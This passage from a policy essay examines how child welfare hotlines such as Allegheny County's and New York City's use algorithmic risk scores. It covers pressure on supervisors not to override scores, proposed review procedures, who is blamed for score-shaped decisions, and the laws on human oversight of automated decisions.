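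Other changes are experiments. Allegheny's staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes ran the score with one family member left out, then with that person included, to see how much difference it made. One call screener was sure that allegations had no effect until the screener added neglect and a caregiver's substance abuse to an old truancy report and the score rose. A supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 on a rerun with no apparent change to the inputs.

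A hotline should give staff a practice copy of the tool for such experiments, so that they don't affect a family's real record. Analysts could look for manipulation in the final scores. If many more referrals suddenly scored 17 and fewer scored 18, just after managers began asking about overrides, someone should compare the entries with the original reports and review the managers' questions. The pattern would not prove that anyone had cheated.

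### Recording the first judgment

A manager can make sense of an override count by also recording what staff thought before they saw the score. The call screener and the supervisor would each read the allegation and the records, then enter "screen in" or "screen out" before the software displayed the score or the protocol notice. Allegheny would have to change its software to do this for supervisors.

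With a believed limit of 20 overrides, as in the earlier example, a manager who counted only overrides would see them fall from 40 to 20 and might take that as an improvement. If first judgments were also on file, the manager would see 20 referrals that supervisors had meant to close but then screened in. Some of those changes might be good ones. Supervisors could explain each in a few words, which would help the manager tell a change based on case history ("the score made me check, and I found an earlier removal") from one that cites only the rule ("high-risk protocol").

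Allegheny's locked risk ratings and Douglas County's team discussions show that staff can form a view before seeing a score, but neither agency set up its arrangement to test whether it relieved pressure. Kawakami and colleagues cite an experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, which found that prompting people to think for themselves can reduce overreliance on an AI's advice. However, it used online participants, and Kawakami and colleagues warn that simulated tasks may not tell us much about work as complicated as screening. The experiment also dealt with people who trust the advice too much, whereas a supervisor who already distrusts the score needs protection more than a prompt to think.

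### Reading agreements as well as overrides

If a review covers only overrides, it misses the needless investigations caused by pressure to follow the score, and staff learn that agreeing with the score is safe. A better review would randomly sample both overrides and agreements, say 20 of each a month, and add ten referrals that were screened in although a supervisor's first judgment was to screen them out.

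The reviewer should first read the file without seeing the score or the decision, write down what they would have done and why, and then compare their answer with both. A reviewer who already knows that the score was 19 and that the supervisor closed the referral may look for a mistake. The reviewer also shouldn't know what later happened to the child, since a reasonable decision can still turn out badly.

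If the reader thinks that five of a month's 20 sampled agreements should have been overrides, the true share could plausibly be from about 11% to 47%. If the same proportion held for a year, or 60 of 240 agreements, the range would narrow to between 20% and 31%. Each month's files are therefore useful as cases to discuss, but only the yearly figures can support conclusions about the hotline as a whole.

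A reader's disagreement with a screening decision doesn't prove the decision was wrong, because experienced screeners often disagree with each other. Having a second person read some of the files would show how much of the apparent error is ordinary difference of opinion. The agency would still need to visit a sample of the families whose referrals it closed.

Kawakami and colleagues similarly recommend giving workers "balanced and contextualized feedback" that covers both the strengths and weaknesses of their judgment and looks at how the worker and the tool reached a decision together. They based this and their other recommendations on interviews and observation, and did not test them. They intended them only for agencies with good reason to expect that a tool's benefits outweigh its harms. Los Angeles County plans to collect reasons for both accepting and rejecting its low-score flags,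 which would partly test the idea, though the default works differently there.

### Keeping reviews out of appraisals

None of these records will stay reliable if managers use them to rate individuals. Allegheny's staff had become fairly good at guessing the score before they ran it. If supervisors thought they would be marked down when their first judgment differed from the score, they could enter the judgment they expected the score to support. Managers would then see high agreement at every stage without learning what the supervisors had actually thought.

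The people who run the learning review should not write anyone's appraisal, and neither the review nor the appraisals should include individual override rates. NaviHealth reportedly did the opposite. A presentation shared with a group of employees showed how they had performed each month against the 1% target, alongside figures such as how many patients they managed each day.

Managers may reasonably object that a careless supervisor could hide behind such a promise, so the agency should say in advance what the promise doesn't cover. Sensible exceptions would be closing a referral without reading the file, falsifying a record, and any case where a child has since come to serious harm. A manager can also appraise a supervisor's work without looking at how often the supervisor agrees with the score. The manager can check whether the supervisor asked the screener to call back when a report was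 vague, and whether they gave a reason another person could follow. A supervisor who overrides often and does these things well may simply be getting unusual referrals.

In a small office, colleagues will recognize each other's cases even with the names removed, so the agency can't promise anonymity. It can promise not to use what people say against them. Staff will probably believe that promise only after a few meetings in which someone admits a mistake and nothing bad happens to them.

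The separation also matters if overrides are used to improve the model. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that a tool could learn from patterns in many workers' overrides. If pressure had suppressed half of those overrides, the model would learn from screen-ins that supervisors thought were mistakes. Its scores might then seem to match staff judgment more closely than before.

### Answering feedback with what changed

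Allegheny's staff stopped giving feedback partly because the replies explained why the score was right. A useful reply would include what the analyst checked and found, and what the agency changed as a result or why it changed nothing.

The supervisor who saw a referral's score fall from 14 to 7 had found something worth investigating. An analyst could compare the saved inputs from the two runs to see whether a record had failed to load. The analyst might reply that the database had timed out, that the team had fixed it and that 12 other referrals needed rerunning. Or the analyst might find that someone had corrected a date of birth between the runs. The supervisor would learn more from either explanation than from an assurance that the model was working properly.

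Not every complaint should lead to a change. If staff objected to every high score for a family with a long history, and reviews found that many of those children did need help, the agency would be right to keep the model as it was, but it could show staff the cases. A short monthly list of reports and outcomes, open to all hotline staff, would also save analysts from answering the same question repeatedly.

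### Choosing measures with staff

Managers will still want a number that shows whether screening is improving. Kawakami and colleagues recommend designing such measures with staff, who are well placed to notice when a measure would create a bad incentive. Lynch, for example, objected to the 1% target by asking what would happen if a patient caught pneumonia in the hospital, or Covid. Case managers could have raised this before the company adopted the target.

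Hotline staff and managers might agree to track how often blind readers would have made the same decision, how often a visit finds a child in danger after a referral was closed, and how often an investigation finds that a family needed no help. Each measure has flaws. Staff could improve the second by screening in every referral, so they need the third as well. Staff and managers could keep tracking the override rate as a warning sign, with a written statement that there is no limit on overrides and that they will question a sudden fall as much as a sudden rise.

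Staff and managers may not agree on a shared measure, because some of the dispute in Allegheny was about values, such as how much weight to give long-term risk. Kawakami and colleagues recommend openly deciding how much influence the tool and the workers should each have. A shared measure can't settle that question, but trying to write one would at least force managers to tell staff how many needless investigations they are willing to accept for each child they reach who needs help.

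### What the procedure costs

The time estimates below are rough assumptions for a hotline the size of Allegheny's, with about 980 discretionary referrals a month. They allow one minute per referral for the two first judgments, half an hour to read each of 50 files, a one-hour monthly meeting for 25 staff, and an hour for an analyst to look into each of 15 reports about the score.

| Step | Tried or only proposed | Staff time |
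|---|---|---|
| Record a first judgment | Partly in use in Allegheny and Douglas County; some support from online experiments | 16 hours a month |
| Read samples of overrides and agreements | Proposed; Los Angeles planned a related exercise | 25 hours a month |
| Hold learning reviews apart from appraisal | Proposed | 25 hours a month |
| Investigate and answer feedback | Proposed in this form; Allegheny had a feedback function | 15 hours a month |
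| Agree measures of quality | Proposed | 36 hours once, for six people in three two-hour meetings |

The monthly steps take 81 hours in total, or about half of one full-time job. A second reader for every file would add another 25 hours, and changing the software would add an initial cost. A large county can manage this, but it may be too much for a hotline with three screeners. Saxena and Guha describe a simple tool, built around caseworkers' own decisions, that led to better outcomes for families, but only after the agency had invested a good deal in the conditions for using it properly.

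A hotline with only a few hours a month for review should record supervisors' first judgments and read the files where a supervisor meant to close a referral but then followed the score, because those are the cases where pressure would cause harm. Reading ten such files a month would take about five hours.

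## Deciding who answers for a decision the score has shaped

When parents or reporters object to a risk score, agencies usually reply that a person makes the decision. In Allegheny County, a supervisor does approve every screening decision. But by giving this reply, agencies also make that supervisor answerable for the result, even when the supervisor doubted the score and did not feel free to reject it.

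### The county's defense

The strongest defense of the tool comes from an ethical review that two academics, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, wrote for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services before the launch. They pointed out that hotline staff were already making these decisions, with errors and prejudices, so the fair comparison was between decisions made with the score and those made without it. They believed the score was more accurate than any alternative and that its errors were easier to measure, so they saw "significant ethical issues" in not using it.

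They also thought a mistaken high score would do less harm at a hotline than in policing. A policing model may lead officers to search young Black men because officers have searched them before. A high score at the hotline leads a caseworker to find out whether the child is at risk, and to help if so. The caseworker can correct the mistake after meeting the family.

This argument relies less on the supervisor than the county's public statements do. Dare and Gambrill wanted experienced staff to exercise judgment about high-scoring families, but suggested that mandated home visits would give them the opportunity. On that view, there would still be a human safeguard even if supervisors could never override the score, because the caseworker would decide what to do next. The position is coherent, but it doesn't help a family harmed by the visit itself.

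Erin Dalton, by then the department's director, made a more practical case to the Associated Press, saying workers shouldn't have to make some 15,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". The county also let outsiders examine the tool. It invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), to public meetings. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, two outside evaluations accounted for about a third of the project's $1.19 million cost.

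Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who helped build the tool, calls it "advisory only" in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* That fairly describes a score of 14 but not a 19, which a supervisor can set aside only by giving written reasons.

### Human oversight as reassurance

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasized that staff kept their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all these approaches fail because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They accept poor advice and reject good advice, and neither training nor explanations reliably solve the problem. Requiring oversight can make matters worse by reassuring the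 public about a tool that is still flawed.

Green also accuses agencies of promoting an algorithm's strengths but playing down its role when challenged. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people raised concerns. Allegheny has done something similar. Dalton defends the score by pointing to the limits of what staff can know, while the department answers worries about it by saying that supervisors have "full discretion".

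The hotline doesn't fit well with Green's claim that people can't catch errors. Green acknowledges that staff there corrected many of the faulty scores, although later evidence that they did so is much stronger for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. He recommends changing a model that ignores something important, or no longer using it. That seems too strict for a hotline. No set of administrative records will include everything a caller says, so supervisors would sometimes need to override even a very good model.

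Green's claim about false reassurance holds up better, and the accounts of pressure strengthen it. He mostly worries that staff won't notice a mistake. Some of Allegheny's staff said they had noticed what they thought was a mistake and followed the score anyway. In those cases, the county could cite the supervisor's discretion as a safeguard even though the supervisor hadn't felt able to use it.

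Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that staff can oversee it, and then to win public approval. Allegheny published its reasons and consulted widely, but consultation is weaker than approval. The best evidence about whether staff could catch errors came after the launch, from a software fault. Green also lists written reasons for overrides among the safeguards researchers should evaluate. Any evaluation of them should try to count the overrides supervisors avoided because they didn't want to write the reasons.

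### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) looks at who gets blamed when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a worker who had only limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that set off the accident.

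The closest match in Allegheny is the software fault that made many early scores too low without the staff's knowledge, rather than an override. Suppose a supervisor had closed a referral with one of those scores and the child had been injured. The file would have shown earlier reports that hotline staff could have found, and it would have named the supervisor as the person who closed the referral. The supervisor would have looked careless, even though the county's software had produced a falsely reassuring score.

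A supervisor who overrides a correct score has more control than the operators Elish describes, so some of the blame may be fair. Elish notes that not every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault. She thinks misplaced blame is more likely just after a highly publicized accident. Her argument is also about public perceptions of blame, which may differ from legal liability.

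### After a needless investigation

Suppose a supervisor sees no point in visiting the truant 15-year-old with a score of 19, but screens the referral in because they expect questions about another override. The caseworker visits, talks to the school and finds no danger.

Probably nobody will be blamed, because the supervisor followed the protocol, managers can say the supervisor was free to override it, and the designers can say the tool only gave advice. The file contains the score and the decision but not the supervisor's doubts, unless the hotline records initial judgments.

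The family will know about the allegation but probably not the score. The caseworker hasn't seen the score and can't explain how it affected the decision. Anjana Samant, an ACLU lawyer, told the ABA Journal that the ACLU knew of no agency that gave the score to parents under investigation or their lawyers. The parents can dispute the truancy allegation, but unless they know the score played a part, they can't argue that old records made it misleading.

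Those records are also hard to correct. The MacArthur Foundation, summarizing an audit of the tool that it helped to fund, reports that the design includes no way to amend past data. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explained in 2019 that, under Pennsylvania's rules, unfounded reports stay in the county's system for a year and 120 days, and confirmed ones for at least five years. Until a report is removed, the model can use it, so one that led to a needless visit may raise the family's score when the school next calls.

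The ABA Journal describes a case in which parents did hear about a score. In 2021, Andrew and Lauren Hackney took their dehydrated seven-month-old daughter to the hospital, and the county took her into custody. Their lawyer, Robin Frank, says that when they asked how to get her back, their caseworker replied that "the machine has labeled you as high-risk". Caseworkers are not supposed to see the score, so either someone had broken the rule or the caseworker was guessing. The account is secondhand and doesn't establish that the score influenced the removal. If the account is accurate, though, the caseworker used the software to avoid answering for a human decision.

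### After a child is harmed

Now suppose the supervisor overrides a score of 19, and a month later someone badly injures the child. The file contains the high score, the protocol notice, the supervisor's name and a reason they may have typed in a minute. The county keeps old scores for quality assurance, so reviewers can see what the supervisor rejected. Pennsylvania also requires official reviews of deaths and near-deaths from suspected abuse, but nothing comparable exists for the family in the previous example.

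One injury doesn't show that the override was unreasonable, since most children with high scores are never removed from home. But the supervisor is still the person most likely to be blamed, and the tool will seem to have been right. Managers can truthfully say they set the default to prevent cases like this, but they also chose the threshold, the staffing and the questions they asked about earlier overrides. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, the audit that MacArthur summarized, argues that such design choices can function as policy decisions.

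A fair inquiry would divide responsibility. The supervisor should answer for whether they read the file and gave a sensible reason. Managers should answer for the rule, the time available and the pressure on the supervisor, and analysts should answer for any error in the score. The same division would work for the truant teenager's family, but someone would first have to open an inquiry.

### The Justice Department's inquiry

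Federal scrutiny of Allegheny's tool has concerned disability, not pressure on staff. In January 2023, *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023), an Associated Press story in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, reported that federal civil rights lawyers were looking into possible discrimination against families with disabilities. Several people had filed complaints the previous fall. Two sources said Justice Department lawyers had urged them to do so, according to the version published by WESA (2023), a Pittsburgh radio station.

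In its December 2023/January 2024 issue, the ABA Journal quoted Frank as saying the department had formally opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment. Frank had filed a complaint for the Hackneys and filed or helped with complaints for two other families. The legal question was whether the tool violated the Americans with Disabilities Act. Robyn Powell, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, argues that the act bars public agencies from using screening criteria that single out disabled people. Putnam-Hornstein replies that every child welfare risk assessment she knows of, on paper or on a computer, includes parents' mental health and substance use.

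No outcome of the inquiry appears to have been made public by late 2026. In May 2025, The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) still cited only the 2023 news of the inquiry. The department can close an investigation without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement doesn't mean that it cleared the tool or that the inquiry is still open.

The Justice Department (2024) has published a finding that Arizona's child welfare agency discriminated against parents with disabilities. It said the concerns about one mother rested on stereotypes and speculation, "not specific things the mother did". The finding wasn't about a risk score, but it suggests why overrides could matter in Allegheny. A supervisor who disregards a parent's old treatment record because it has no bearing on the allegation is looking at what the parent did. If supervisors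 don't feel free to do that, their power to override the score is a weak defense for the county against a discrimination complaint.

### What the law requires of human review

Pennsylvania law gives little protection to a supervisor who disagrees with the score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that the discretion to investigate or dismiss less serious referrals belongs to the county, so a supervisor has only the discretion the county delegates. The county could presumably delegate less.

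US courts have accepted human discretion as a safeguard without asking much about how freely people use it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score that may never change a decision has no purpose. Allegheny has a similar difficulty. Under its policy, the score should never override clinical judgment, but the department was disappointed when the protocols produced little extra agreement.

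Federal guidance on AI doesn't protect county screeners who disagree with a risk score. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memo replacing its 2024 rules on the government's own use of AI. It gave federal agencies a year to put safeguards in place for "high-impact" uses, including trained staff, human oversight and, where appropriate, a timely human review for people who appeal. The memo doesn't bind county hotlines. Even in federal agencies, it requires capable people to be involved but doesn't protect them from a manager who dislikes their disagreeing with the system.

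European law goes further. Since May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions with serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. Under regulators' guidance, token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a European hotline whose staff felt bound to follow scores might not avoid the restriction just because a person signed the decision. The rule mainly protects the family, but it also gives the agency a reason to let staff disagree with scores.

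The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to protecting the worker. Article 14 requires systems the act classes as high-risk to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires organizations using such systems to give those people the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A supervisor could reasonably argue that an unspoken limit on overrides takes away that authority. But the act doesn't expressly forbid managers from counting overrides or disciplining people for them.

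The act doesn't bind Allegheny. As adopted, it applied these duties to a list of sensitive uses from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay for those uses, to December 2027 at the latest, so an agency should check which date is in force. The list includes decisions on eligibility for essential public benefits and services but doesn't name the screening of child abuse reports, so an agency would need legal advice on whether its tool is covered.

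### New York City's hidden scores

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) also says its staff make the decisions, but they never see the scores. NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists six tools at the agency. The oldest, in use since May 2018, ranks open investigations by the likelihood that a child will be the subject of a confirmed allegation of physical or sexual abuse within two years. A quality assurance unit reviews the investigations ranked highest, because it can review only about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 a year.

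According to The Markup, a senior specialist reviewing a case may hold an "action meeting" and direct investigators to do more interviews or consult the agency's lawyers. ACS doesn't tell families, their lawyers or its caseworkers that the algorithm flagged the case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, said that nothing in the documents her office receives in these cases suggests the use of such tools.

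The Markup also obtained an internal audit, which found that the model predicted severe harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as a child being under one year old. But severe harm is so rare that the predictions were "more likely to be incorrect than correct". The audit also found that the data probably contained some bias. An ACS spokesperson said the agency used audits to check for racial differences in performance, but hadn't studied whether the extra review changed case outcomes.

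The dispute continued in August 2026, when Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) accused ACS of encoding prejudice against poor and Black families with very little public oversight. Defector reports that ACS considers such oversight unnecessary because the tools only prioritize cases for employees to review. Part of the criticism is out of date, because Defector describes a model based on cases from 2013 and 2014, and the city's March 2026 disclosure says ACS has retrained it on investigations from 2012 to 2022. But the disclosure doesn't list the model's variables, so a parent still can't tell whether it uses the family's neighborhood or the mother's age.

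Hiding the score removes the pressure to agree with it, because staff have nothing to override. It also prevents them from correcting it, even though ACS cites them as its safeguard. A reviewer can decide that a case needs no further work but can't point out that the model relied on a misleading record. A caseworker may object to the reviewer's instructions without knowing that an algorithm chose the case.

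New York City law requires agencies to disclose their algorithmic tools every year. The latest report covers 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 55 tools a year earlier. These disclosures give critics something to examine, but they don't show parents whether a tool flagged their case or protect workers who object. The City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024) would create an office to assess tools before agencies use them and to take complaints from the public. The council's page listed the bill as awaiting the mayor's signature, so anyone who wants to complain would need to check whether it became law and whether the office is open.

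A proposed state law, the Digital Fairness Act, would require a civil rights audit before agencies used such tools, and would require agencies to inform the people affected and let them contest the decision. Letting families challenge needless investigations could indirectly help workers. Managers would then have to answer for those investigations as well as for missed children, and a supervisor's decision to close a referral might look less risky by comparison.

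Only one of the New York bills, *NYC Council Introduction 161* (2026), is directly about staff. It would require reports on how algorithmic tools affect city employees and change their responsibilities. It was introduced in January and was in committee in March. The bill would not protect staff from discipline, but the reports could be useful if they covered how often managers had questioned or disciplined staff for disagreeing with a tool.
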